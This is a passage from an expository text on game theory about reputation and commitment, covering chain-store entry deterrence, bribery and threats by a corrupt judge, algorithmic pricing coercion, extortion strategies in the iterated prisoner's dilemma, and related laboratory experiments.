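The stores that do choose differ in how much a fight costs them, and the entrants differ in what they could earn elsewhere. Each player knows only its own figure. A store fights if its cost is below a cutoff, which falls as fewer markets remain, so no player has to randomise. A late fight therefore rules out stores with high fighting costs. The equilibrium is unique without any extra condition on beliefs.

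Fights can also happen early because some entrants have such poor alternatives that they enter even when a fight is certain. If 10 per cent of entrants are like this and the store values each market 0.9 times as much as the one before, then with many markets left it will fight even if a fight costs up to about 4.3 times what it gains by keeping one entrant out.

If no entrant is that desperate, Milgrom and Roberts can put an upper limit on the number of entries. Suppose that an entrant gets 0 from a fight, 1 from unopposed entry and at least 0.75 from staying out. If entrants initially see a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store is the kind that always fights, a store that fights everyone will face at most four entries, however many markets there are. The limit is nine if the chance is one in a million and 14 if it is one in a billion.

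The threat can deter entry even when the entrants know that fighting hurts the store. Milgrom and Roberts give an example in which two entrants both know this, but the store can't rule out that the second is unsure. The store would fight the first entrant to preserve any doubt the second might have. The first entrant foresees this and stays out. Selten's argument doesn't apply here because it needs the store's weakness to be common knowledge.

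### Many followers who each play once

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine generalised these results in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989). A long-lived leader meets a series of followers, each of whom plays one round and sees what happened before. The followers give positive probability, however small, to the leader being a type that always takes the action the real leader would most like to commit to. In every Nash equilibrium, a patient enough leader then gets nearly its commitment payoff or more.

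The proof limits how often punishment can surprise the followers. Suppose a new follower arrives each round of the tantrum game, and punishment costs it 4 while payment costs it 3. It refuses only if it thinks the chance of punishment is at most 3/4. By Bayes' rule, each punishment after a refusal then multiplies the probability that the leader is the committed type by at least 4/3. That probability can't exceed 1, so if it starts at one in a thousand and the leader punishes every refusal, there can be at most 24 refusals in the whole game.

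An ordinary leader can always imitate the committed type. Over 1,000 rounds it then collects at least 976 payments and carries out at most 24 punishments, for a total of at least 952, compared with a commitment payoff of 1,000. In an endless game with discounting, the leader does worst if all 24 refusals come first. Its average payoff per round is then at least 0.57 with a discount factor of 0.99 and 0.95 with a factor of 0.999, compared with a commitment payoff of 1. A small doubt about the leader's type therefore rules out most of the range of payoffs that the folk theorem allows in the endless game.

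The leader has to stay in the game long enough to be believed. Luo (2025), in *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, studies incumbents for whom giving way may end the game, for example because the successful entrant displaces them. Even a very patient incumbent can then earn only its threat value, since the game may end before reputation matters. Luo finds that the incumbent recovers its commitment payoff if the game is likely enough to continue and the entrants' choices depend only on how likely they think the incumbent is to be committed.

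Information from other sources can also undermine a bluff. In Dilmé and Kolb's *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (2025), news about the incumbent's true type arrives over time whatever the incumbent does. A longer game makes a reputation more valuable but also gives entrants more time to learn the truth, and deterrence survives in very long games only under some conditions. In Khachatryan and Lukyanov's *Entry Deterrence with Partial Reputation Spillovers* (2025), there are two markets, and entrants in one only sometimes see what the incumbent did in the other. When conduct is easier to see, the weak incumbent fights more at first, but later entry also rises because more entrants notice when it gives way.

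### One follower who plays every round

The tantrum leader faces the same follower throughout. Kreps and Wilson note that their equilibrium of the chain store game stays the same if one entrant gets all the opportunities to enter, as long as the store knows that entrant's payoffs.

The outcome changes if the entrant can build a reputation too. Suppose there is a small chance that the entrant would rather enter and be fought than stay out. An ordinary entrant may then keep entering and enduring fights, hoping to convince the store that it can't be scared off. Both sides lose while this lasts, and each waits for the other to give in.

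Kreps and Wilson solve a version in which play is continuous. With Selten's payoffs, a 0.1 per cent chance that the store is strong exactly balances a 1 per cent chance that the entrant is strong. If the entrant's chance of being strong is 1 per cent or more, a weak store expects to gain nothing. If it is 0.5 per cent, a weak store expects half of what it would get from an entrant known to be ordinary.

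A long-lived follower also weakens Fudenberg and Levine's argument. A follower who plays only once will pay if it expects to be punished for refusing. One who will play again may refuse even when it expects punishment, because it hopes for better treatment later or fears that paying will make things worse. The argument still limits how many times punishment can surprise the follower, but this no longer limits how many times the follower refuses.

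In *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests* (1993), Klaus Schmidt found a class of games in which reputation still works. If the leader's preferred commitment holds the follower to its threat value, a leader who is sufficiently more patient than the follower gets at least nearly its commitment payoff. The tantrum round with the harsher punishment meets this condition, because a follower who faces certain punishment does best by paying, and the 3 it loses by paying is the most the leader can force it to lose. Such a follower risks little by paying, since this can't leave it worse off than the leader could make it anyway.

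Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas, in *Reputation and Perfection in Repeated Common Interest Games* (1997), studied two equally patient players who both like the same outcome best, one of whom might be committed to the move that leads there. They showed that, despite these common interests, this player can end up close to its threat value when the players are very patient and the chance of commitment is very small.

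In *Reputation in Long-Run Relationships* (2012), Alp Atakan and Mehmet Ekmekci recovered a strong result for equally patient players. Their games have no last round, and within each round the players move one after another and see each other's moves. A very patient leader gets the highest payoff that still leaves the follower at least its threat value, provided that the players' interests conflict strictly or the leader's favourite outcome gives the follower more than its threat value.

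### What the tantrum leader should be suspected of

The running example does have a last round, and one punishment is too weak to secure a payment. The leader therefore needs a reputation for punishing repeatedly, and it matters which kind of repeated punisher the follower thinks the leader might be.

Suppose the follower gives probability p to a leader who demands one payment in round 1 and responds to a refusal with grim punishment, which continues until the end whatever the follower does. After refusing, the follower has no reason to pay later, so an ordinary leader gains nothing by imitating this type and gives up immediately. The follower therefore expects to lose 10p by refusing, and pays only if p is at least 0.3. If p were one in a thousand, the follower would pay only if the game had at least 3,000 rounds.

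Now suppose the suspected type is forgiving. It punishes every refusal until it has received one payment, and then leaves the follower alone. An ordinary leader can gain by imitating this type, because a follower who has been punished may still pay to make it stop. (Let a punishment cost the leader 0.5 here, since nobody would give up 1 to collect 1.)

With three rounds left, refusing costs the follower at most 3, so it pays only if it is certain of being punished. With four rounds left, an ordinary leader no longer punishes, so refusing costs the follower 4 if the leader is the forgiving type and nothing otherwise. The follower therefore pays if p is at least 3/4. With five rounds left, an ordinary leader punishes just often enough that a punishment raises the follower's estimate of p to 3/4. A punished follower loses 1 immediately and expects to lose another 3. So the follower pays if it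 thinks punishment is at least 3/4 likely, which requires a p of only 9/16.

Each additional round multiplies the threshold by 3/4, so with m rounds left it is (3/4)ᵐ⁻³, or about 13 per cent in the ten-round game. A doubt of one in a thousand reaches the threshold once the game has 28 rounds, whereas the grim type requires 3,000. Grim punishment is the best threat for a leader who can commit, but it is much less useful to a leader who must rely on the follower's doubt.

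Even so, this leader collects only one payment, because the type it imitates asks for only one. A committed leader would collect nine payments over 28 rounds.

### Bribes, threats and a corrupt judge

In the chain store game an entrant can only enter or stay out, so a small chance of a fight may have no effect. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2005), in *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available*, let the leader choose how much money to ask for or offer. Because the leader can adjust the amount, it can profit from even a tiny doubt a follower has about it, with as few as two targets.

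One of their applications is a judge who asks each defendant for a bribe and threatens a harsher sentence than the defendant deserves. An unjust sentence also hurts the judge, since it may attract an investigation. Suppose it lowers the judge's payoff by 1 and the defendant's by 10, one defendant in ten never pays, and defendants think there is one chance in a thousand that the judge is the type who always carries out the threat. The model gives these figures for five defendants if nobody has refused so far.

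| Defendants left | Chance that refusing brings a harsh sentence | Most the defendant will pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 10 |
| 4 | 88% | 8.82 |
| 3 | 8.9% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.9% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 |

The first defendant already pays in full. The harsh sentences also really happen, because sooner or later the judge meets someone who won't pay.

Dal Bó and colleagues apply this to a dispute over Thomas Maloney, a judge in Cook County, Illinois, who took bribes. The law professor Ian Ayres argued that Maloney had a reason to be harsh on defendants who had not paid, to extract more from later ones, and that those who had not paid should get new trials. Richard Posner, one of the appeal judges, doubted that the bribes had affected those cases. Dal Bó and colleagues side with Ayres. Their model shows that the incentive exists, even for a judge who will hear only a few more cases. The model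 can't show whether Maloney acted on it, and they acknowledge that the game may have other equilibria.

The same model covers a lobby that wants a favour from a series of officials. If the lobby can do enough damage at low cost, it pays less than the favour costs the official, or even collects money as well. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest this explains why bribes to politicians often look so small compared with what they buy.

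### What players do in the laboratory

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, ran the first of these tests with a reputation for keeping promises. In each of eight periods, a lender decided whether to lend, and a borrower who received a loan then repaid it or kept the money. Most borrowers earned more by keeping the money, but a few earned more by repaying. According to the theory, the ordinary borrowers should repay in the early periods to look trustworthy, then default more and more often.

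After many repetitions, play was roughly like this, except that borrowers repaid more often and until later than the theory predicted. Camerer and Weigelt could account for the difference by assuming that lenders arrived with a "homemade" belief that there was an extra 17 per cent chance that a borrower would prefer to repay. Other experimenters got similar results with the same payoffs. But when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour moved in a direction that the theory did not predict and no such homemade belief could explain.

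In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) tested threats by having one store face eight different entrants in turn. Weak stores often fought all the early entrants, even in sessions where the experimenters had created no strong stores, so either the players suspected that some stores were strong anyway or the weak stores fought for other reasons. Jung and colleagues rejected several predictions of Kreps and Wilson's model.

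In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter (2011) used the same payoffs at Princeton and varied the number of entrants. One third of the defenders were strong. A weak defender earned 300 points if the entrant stayed out, 160 for giving way and 70 for fighting. The players played the whole sequence four times, and their points earned them $18 to $30 each.

With eight entrants, the model predicts that the first three stay out and that a weak defender would fight any that entered. After that, entrants who have never seen the defender give way should enter about 36 per cent of the time. With four entrants, 36 per cent should enter from the start. A weak defender gives up 90 points to fight and gains 140 when an entrant stays out, so it is indifferent between fighting and giving way when entrants stay out with probability 90/140, or 64 per cent.

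The players departed from these predictions in three ways. More than 80 per cent of first entrants came in when there were four entrants, and the rate was similarly high when there were eight. Most weak defenders gave way to the first entrant, and those facing eight entrants fought the first 24 percentage points less often than those facing four, although they had more to gain from a reputation. Once weak defenders had started fighting, they went on too long, and many gave way only to the last entrant. Tingley and Walter report that in Jung and colleagues' experiment, too, half of the inexperienced weak defenders who had not yet given way fought the second-to-last entrant.

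From about the third entrant on, defenders who had never given way still deterred many challengers, and entrants were significantly more likely to challenge a defender who had given way. With practice, weak defenders fought early entrants more often, but even in the fourth run of the eight-entrant game they gave way to the first entrant about half the time.

In a follow-up with a single round, where a reputation is useless, weak defenders chose to fight only 8 per cent of the time. Most of the fighting in the longer games was therefore meant to build a reputation, not to satisfy a taste for punishing. But the players did not calculate the value of a reputation in the way Kreps and Wilson's model assumes, since doubling the number of entrants made little difference.

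The averages also combine two kinds of weak defender. Some nearly always gave way, and several of them explained afterwards that 160 was more than 70, as if there were no later rounds. Others nearly always fought. One wrote that a weak defender should fight in the first three rounds of four and give way in the last, when nobody would see the result. Players like this may have valued looking tough for its own sake, but only when others would see it.

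Tingley and Walter asked defenders to decide in advance how they would respond to a challenge, so choosing to fight cost them nothing if the entrant stayed out. This could make fighting look more attractive, but in the single-round follow-up, choosing in advance rather than after the challenge made almost no difference.

Experiments with more realistic markets have produced less fighting. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) review attempts to get players to set prices that drive out a rival. Isaac and Smith found no such behaviour in 1985, even under conditions that strongly favoured it. Harrison found it in 1988 with several markets. A decade later, Goeree and Gomez could not reproduce this result with the same design, and succeeded only after simplifying it. The chain store experiments are simpler still, since a defender has just two responses and everyone sees which one it chose.

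## What gives a leader commitment, and how it can fail

A leader who can't rely on the follower's doubt has to give up the ability to change its mind. Following Schelling, Huck and Müller (1998) require in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* that the commitment be irreversible and that the leader communicate it reliably to the follower.

### Contracts, agents and programs

The house buyer in Schelling's example bets $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. Suppose the seller ignores the bet and holds out for $18,000. The other party to the bet gets nothing if the sale falls through, so both gain if the buyer pays $1,000 to call off the bet and then buys the house. A seller who foresees this has no reason to lower the price. The bet binds the buyer only if he can't reach the other party in time or if that party has reasons to refuse.

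A leader can also hire someone else to do the punishing. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, mention a chain store whose managers have contracts that give them strong incentives to fight entrants. Entrants may doubt such a contract, since the store and its managers could renegotiate it. In the tantrum game, suppose the leader pays an agent 0.1 for each punishment. After a refusal in round 1, the leader would lose 11 from ten punishments, including the 1 it pays the agent. Both would be better off if the leader instead paid the agent 2 to do nothing, so a follower who knows about the contract still refuses. Delegation works only if the agent would turn down such offers, for example because it gains more from punishing than the leader loses.

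Nobody can renegotiate with a program that runs unattended, but its owner can still rewrite it. Companies that sell pricing software to shops advertise that customers can "set it and forget it". Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, note that firms revise their pricing rules infrequently, even when the program changes prices quickly. They work out what a firm can gain from such a program.

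### A program that reacts faster than its rival

In one model, two firms sell competing products. One firm, the leader, uses a program that can change the leader's price while the rival's price stays fixed. The rival sets its price at the start of each period to maximize its profit in that period alone. The leader's reaction applies for a share α of the period. If the program can react after 15 minutes and the rival changes its price once an hour, α is 3/4.

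The program has a target price for each firm and starts every period at its own. If the rival charges its target price, the program keeps the leader's price where it is. If the rival charges anything else, the program switches to the price that earns the leader most against it. Write R for the rival's profit, p* and l* for the rival's and the leader's target prices, and s(p) for the program's reaction to a price p. The rival complies if, for every other price p,

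R(p*, l*) ≥ (1 − α)R(p, l*) + αR(p, s(p)).

The left side is the rival's profit from complying. The right side is its profit from undercutting, when it faces the leader's high price until the program reacts and a lower price afterwards.

In the main example, neither firm has any costs, and each sells 1 − 0.75 × its own price + 0.5 × the other's price. If the program reacts instantly, it answers a rival's price p with a price of (2 + p)/3. A rival that ignores its target price then earns the most, 0.76, by charging 1.14. The leader therefore chooses the target prices that earn it the most while leaving the rival at least 0.76.

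| Situation | Leader's price | Rival's price | Leader's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, both set prices at once | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Full commitment, no speed advantage | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Instant reaction, no commitment | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Instant reaction and full commitment | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| Full collusion | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

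A leader with only speed or only commitment gains little. With both, it earns 61 per cent more than under competition and 21 per cent more than its share of a cartel's profits. Its program pushes the rival's price above the cartel's so that customers move to the leader. Customers as a whole do worse than under a cartel, and the two firms' combined profit is also slightly lower.

The leader needs commitment here mainly to keep its promise not to cut its price if the rival obeys. If the rival undercuts, the program's reaction is the leader's most profitable price anyway, so that threat is credible without commitment. But if the rival obeys and charges 2.15, the leader could cut its own price to 1.38 and earn 1.44 in that period instead of 1.21. A rival that expected this would not charge 2.15. Brown and MacKay also consider a harsher program that reacts by charging 0, the cost of production.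 The leader would not want to carry out that threat, but committing to it would reduce the rival's best alternative to 0.33 and let the leader earn about 1.49.

The commitment doesn't have to be complete. The program stays in place each period with probability γ, the leader's discount factor is β, and only the product βγ matters. With instant reaction and a βγ of one half, the prices are still about 1.50 and 1.75, and the leader earns about 1.13. With full commitment, the leader earns more than its share of the cartel's profits once α is above roughly 0.5, and the rival's price exceeds the cartel's once α is above roughly 0.8. The effect weakens gradually as the number of competitors grows. Against ten rivals without such programs, prices are still 18 per cent above the competitive level.

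These results come from a model, and Brown and MacKay do not show that any firm uses such a rule. They cite research on petrol stations that fits part of the model. In Germany, stations that adopted pricing programs changed their prices more often and charged more. Elsewhere, prices rose after a legal settlement stopped one retailer from quickly observing its rivals' prices while the others still could.

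### A rival that learns by trial and error

A rival that calculates its best reply has to know the program's rule. Brown and MacKay therefore also simulate a rival that knows only its own price and profit. After each period, it moves its price in the direction that has been raising its profit. When both firms set prices at the same time, this rival settles at the competitive price of 1 after about 15 periods.

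Against this rival, the leader's program charges a fixed fraction of whatever the rival charges. If the program reacts instantly, the best fraction in the example is 12/13. Because the program follows every price change, the rival wins few customers by cutting its price and loses few by raising it. The rival therefore profits from raising its price, up to 1.73. The leader then charges 1.60 and earns 1.07, still more than its share under a cartel, and the rival earns 0.87.

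In one simulation with α = 0.7, the rival started below the competitive price and reached the program's target after about 20 periods. Brown and MacKay also started the rival from 1,000 different prices, for many reaction speeds and price-step sizes, and it always ended at the target. For every reaction speed, the rival reached the target in fewer than ten periods on average with at least one step size. Random changes in demand made the rival's price path more erratic, but the average price still reached the same level.

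The tantrum leader could not gain by threatening a follower who learns in this way, but a fast program can, because it punishes the rival within the period over which the rival measures its profit. The leader doesn't have to announce its rule, since the rule affects the rival's profit every period.

### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

A fixed rule can also take the larger share without any speed advantage, if the game has no known last round. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a family of such rules that look back only one round. With the same payoffs as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma (5, 3, 1 and 0), an *extortion strategy* forces the relation

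s_L − 1 = χ(s_F − 1),

where s_L and s_F are the leader's and the follower's average payoffs per round. The leader chooses χ, the *extortion factor*. If χ is 3, the leader's gain over mutual defection is always three times the follower's, whatever the follower does.

The leader cooperates with a probability that depends on the previous round. The parameter φ sets how strongly the leader reacts to that round, and it can take any value greater than 0 and at most 1/(4χ + 1).

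| Previous round | Leader's probability of cooperating | With χ = 3 and φ = 1/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 − 2φ(χ − 1) | 11/13 |
| Only the leader cooperated | 1 − φ(4χ + 1) | 1/2 |
| Only the follower cooperated | φ(χ + 4) | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson prove the relation with determinants, but simple bookkeeping also shows why it holds. Count the leader's level of cooperation in a round as 1 if it cooperated and 0 if it defected. The rule changes the expected level from one round to the next by

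φ[(leader's payoff − 1) − χ(follower's payoff − 1)].

After mutual cooperation, for example, the bracket is 2 − 3 × 2 = −4, so the level falls from 1 to 1 − 4/26 = 11/13. The level always lies between 0 and 1, so its changes must average to zero over a long game. The bracket therefore averages zero too, which gives the relation between the two payoffs.

The follower can raise its own payoff only by raising the leader's payoff χ times as much, and both payoffs are highest when the follower always cooperates. The leader then averages (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) and the follower (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ). With χ = 3, the leader cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds and averages 3.73, while the follower averages 1.91. As χ grows, the leader's payoff approaches 13/3, the maximum the linear program gave for a committed leader in this game, and the follower's payoff approaches 1, so the follower has almost no reason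 to cooperate.

Press and Dyson prove that remembering more rounds doesn't help the follower. They also simulated a follower that improved its strategy in small steps against a leader with χ = 5. In all ten runs they show, the leader ended up with the maximum of 3.94 and the follower with 1.59.

In Press and Dyson's account, the outcome depends on whether the follower thinks the leader might change its strategy. If the leader has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", refusing only lowers the follower's payoff. If the leader is watching, the follower can refuse in the hope of better terms. They compare this to the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept the split or reject it, leaving both with nothing.

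### People against a fixed program

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each play 60 rounds against a program. The students did not know the number of rounds or that their opponent was a program. Each point in the usual payoff table was worth a tenth of a euro. Two of the four programs were extortionate, with factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were "generous", meaning that they also tied the two players' payoffs together but bore the larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation. Against all four, a student who wanted the most money should have cooperated in every round.

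| Program | Students | Program's average per round (cents) | Student's average per round (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | 19.2 | 12.8 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | 20.8 | 16.5 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 23.7 | 28.0 |

The extortionate programs beat their opponents but earned less than the generous ones. If the students had always cooperated, the strongly extortionate program would have earned 37.3 cents per round, almost twice what it got. But the students cooperated 34 per cent of the time against the extortionate programs, compared with 68 per cent against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing generous programs.

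Against strong extortion, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost 1.1 cents per round and cost the program 2.9. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as punishment for unfairness, and more than half of the students said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions. But 60 rounds may also have been too few for the students to learn that cooperating earned them more. Hilbe and colleagues reply that the generous programs were equally complex. However, the generous programs always cooperated after mutual cooperation, which is easier to notice than the strongly extortionate program's cooperating 69 per cent of the time. The students also tended to copy the program's last move, cooperating 81 per cent of the time after it had cooperated and 22 per cent otherwise, so a program that often defected would have received less cooperation even from people who didn't mind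 unfairness.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested both explanations with 256 students. They used the strongly extortionate and strongly generous programs, told half of the students that they were playing a computer, and ran the game for 60 or 500 rounds. Extortion earned more than generosity only when the students knew they were playing a computer and played 500 rounds, averaging 2.94 points per round against 2.26. When the students knew but played 60 rounds, the two programs earned about the same. When the students didn't know, generosity earned more at both lengths.

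The students who knew they were playing a machine and had time to learn also gave in more. They cooperated with the extortionate program 56 per cent of the time in the first 100 rounds and 76 per cent in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds the program averaged 3.13, more than it would get from mutual cooperation but well below its maximum of 3.73. People therefore seem to accept an unequal split more readily from a machine whose behavior they can't change by punishing it, but they need time to learn that they can't do better.

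Players who face a human extortioner hope to change that person's behaviour. Milinski (2021), in *Extortion*, reviews experiments in which students played one another. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), some pairs played for a bonus that one of them could win by outscoring the other. Players with a chance of the bonus often used extortion and kept using it when their partners resisted, so the partners gave in. The resistance still reduced the extortioners' earnings so much that extortion was profitable only because of the bonus, which acted much like a payment for keeping a commitment. Without a bonus, players were generous.

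The power to replace a partner had a similar effect. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) let one player play separately with two others. In some groups, this player could swap one of them for a waiting substitute every ten rounds. Almost half of the players with this power became extortionate, compared with a single player in the groups without it. Among the players with this power, the extortionate ones earned more than the others. A player loses little by replacing someone, so they can carry out this threat without any commitment.

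### When the follower can't see the commitment clearly

In most of these models, the follower either knows the leader's commitment exactly or faces it long enough to feel its effects. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens if the follower has a slight chance of misperceiving the leader's move. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, in which each player chooses S or C. The leader's payoff is listed first.

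| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

This game works like Conitzer's. The follower wants to match the leader's action. The leader gets 1 more from playing C than from playing S, whatever the follower does. The leader gets 4 if both players choose at the same time, and 5 if it moves first and the follower sees it play S.

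Now suppose the follower sees the wrong move 1 per cent of the time. If it is sure that the leader has played S, it will treat any sign of C as an error and play S anyway. The leader could then switch to C and get 6, so the follower can't be sure of S. In the only equilibrium without randomising, both play C, and the leader's advantage disappears however small the chance of error.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on excluding random choices. In another equilibrium of the example, the leader plays S 99 per cent of the time. The follower plays S whenever it sees S and about 49 per cent of the time when it sees C. The leader averages 4.99, almost the full value of commitment. Turocy finds that such an equilibrium exists as long as the follower sees the right move at least three quarters of the time, and even at that limit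 the leader gets 4.5.

In a third equilibrium, the leader plays S only 1 per cent of the time and gets about 4.01. This leaves open why the players would choose the equilibrium that favours the leader. Van Damme and Hurkens offer a theory that selects it. Adolph and Wolfstetter call their own similar principle unusual because it selects an equilibrium in which players are indifferent between their moves over one in which each player strictly prefers its own move.

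Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on 120 economics students, who played a similar game for five rounds with a new partner each time. With a 1 per cent chance of error, 13 of the 20 leaders played S in the first round and 19 in the last, when 18 of their followers matched them. With a 10 per cent chance, the number rose from 7 to 14. As players gained experience, play therefore moved towards the leader's preferred outcome, against Bagwell's prediction. Five rounds are too few to show that this always happens, but a small chance of error clearly did not destroy the leader's advantage.

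The follower may also have to pay to see the leader's move. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of looking leaves the players with the same payoffs as if the follower couldn't see the move at all. A follower who is sure of the leader's move has no reason to pay to check it, so the leader has no reason to keep to it. Commitment regains its value if the players sometimes make mistakes. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds that in some contests commitment also keeps its value if the follower can choose how much to spend on a more accurate signal.

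Adolph and Wolfstetter apply Bagwell's argument to the chain store. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a few stores enjoy fighting. In Adolph and Wolfstetter's, a few stores can instead bind themselves to a full plan for all towns, and entrants see the plan with a small chance of error. Entrants learn nothing from the announcement, because they already know which plan a committed store would choose and dismiss any other as an error, and a store without commitment can announce the same plan for free.

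Suppose a committed store plans at least one fight, the last of them in a certain town. A store without commitment would not fight there, because all later competitors will enter anyway. In earlier towns it would have imitated a committed store, so the entrant in this town has learned nothing about which kind it faces. The entrant still thinks commitment unlikely, so it enters. The committed store must then go through with a costly fight that deters nobody, and it would have done better to leave that fight out of its plan. No plan with a fight can therefore be part of an equilibrium, so every competitor enters and no store fights, as in Selten's original argument. Adolph and Wolfstetter exclude random plans but grant that allowing them might restore some of the value of commitment.

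The tantrum leader is less exposed to this problem than the leader in Bagwell's example. If the follower expects grim punishment and dismisses contrary signs as errors, the follower pays three times. The leader would gain nothing by secretly leaving out the punishments, because it never has to use them. The three payments therefore remain an equilibrium when there are small errors. The outcome with no payments is also an equilibrium, because a follower who expects no punishment dismisses any sign of a threat, and a leader who bound itself anyway would lose 10. The leader can choose between these outcomes if the follower sees its announcement perfectly, but with errors the outcome depends on the follower's expectations.

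### When the leader doesn't know the follower's cost

Even a commitment that the follower sees and believes can fail if the leader has misjudged what the follower is willing to pay. Suppose the leader in the ten-round game demands three payments and backs them with grim punishment. With probability 0.8, a payment costs the follower 3, and it pays three times. With probability 0.2, a payment costs it 12. Even a single payment would then cost more than ten punishments, so the follower refuses and the leader has to punish ten times. The leader expects

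0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 0.4.

If the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, the leader's expected payoff from the threat is 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 10 = −0.25, so it would do better to make no threat. The break-even point is the same as when the follower might not hear the threat, so the threat is worth making only if the follower is at least about 77 per cent likely to be the type that gives in.

A shorter threat helps a little. Nine rounds of punishment are just enough to make the cheaper follower willing to pay three times, assuming it pays when indifferent. The leader then expects 0.6 in the first case and 0 in the second. The leader can't stop punishing after a few refusals, even though it knows by then that further punishment is pointless. If its rule spared followers who keep refusing, the cheaper follower could also refuse for a few rounds and escape the payments.

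### How the follower can fight back

The leader's uncertainty gives the follower a reason to lie. Chen and colleagues mention online customers who know that shops set personal prices and change their credit cards to mislead the shops. The follower has to lie before the leader commits. In the example with two possible costs, the leader makes its threat because it thinks the follower is 80 per cent likely to be the lower-cost one. If the lower-cost follower gets that estimate below 77 per cent, the leader drops the threat of ten punishments and the follower saves 9. Chen and colleagues also show that a follower who knows the whole game can quickly compute its most profitable lie, at least if the leader doesn't randomise.

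A leader can protect itself by committing before a follower claims to be unable to pay, or by choosing a rule that ignores such claims. It then risks punishing a follower who really can't pay.

The follower can also make a threat pointless by first binding itself to refuse. The table shows the players' totals in the ten-round game, with the leader's listed first.

| | Follower stays free to choose | Follower binds itself to refuse |
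|---|---|---|
| Leader binds itself to punish | 3, −9 | −10, −10 |
| Leader makes no threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The follower gains 9 if its commitment stops the leader from making the threat. But if each has to decide without seeing the other's choice, committing never helps the follower. It loses 10 instead of 9 if the leader has made the threat, and gets 0 either way if the leader hasn't. The follower's commitment therefore has to meet the same conditions as the leader's, and the leader has to see it before deciding whether to make the threat.

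### When both sides can commit

If both have already bound themselves, the follower to refuse and the leader to punish, each loses 10 and neither can stop. Two extortioners in the prisoner's dilemma can get stuck in a similar way. Neither ever cooperates after a round in which both defected, so after one such round they always defect and get 1 each. Milinski argues that this limits how common extortion can become, because extortioners do worse as they meet more extortioners. He suggests that about 40 per cent of people might be potential extortioners, but he bases this on a few experiments, some of which gave players a special reason to extort.

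Press and Dyson point to a better outcome for two players who both know about such strategies. A player can set the other's average payoff anywhere between 1 and 3, but can't set its own. Suppose a player always cooperates after mutual cooperation, cooperates with probability 0.8 after being the only one to cooperate, with probability 0.3 after being the only one to defect, and with probability 0.2 after mutual defection. The other player then averages 3 whatever it does. If both agree to use this strategy, each averages 3 and neither can gain by defecting. If one breaks the agreement, the other can lower its payoff.

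Firms may instead compete for the advantage. In earlier work, Brown and MacKay found that prices stay above the competitive level when both firms commit to rules that react to each other's prices. They warn that firms could also enter a wasteful race to react faster, as traders have done in financial markets.

A third party may decide who gets the advantage. An online marketplace, for example, can control how often its sellers change prices and what software they use. In Brown and MacKay's example, a marketplace that valued its customers' gains as highly as its sellers' profits would allow neither speed advantages nor commitment. One that cared only about the sellers' combined profits would give one seller full commitment and an α of about 0.8. One that also sold its own products and cared only about the profits from those would give itself instant reaction and full commitment.
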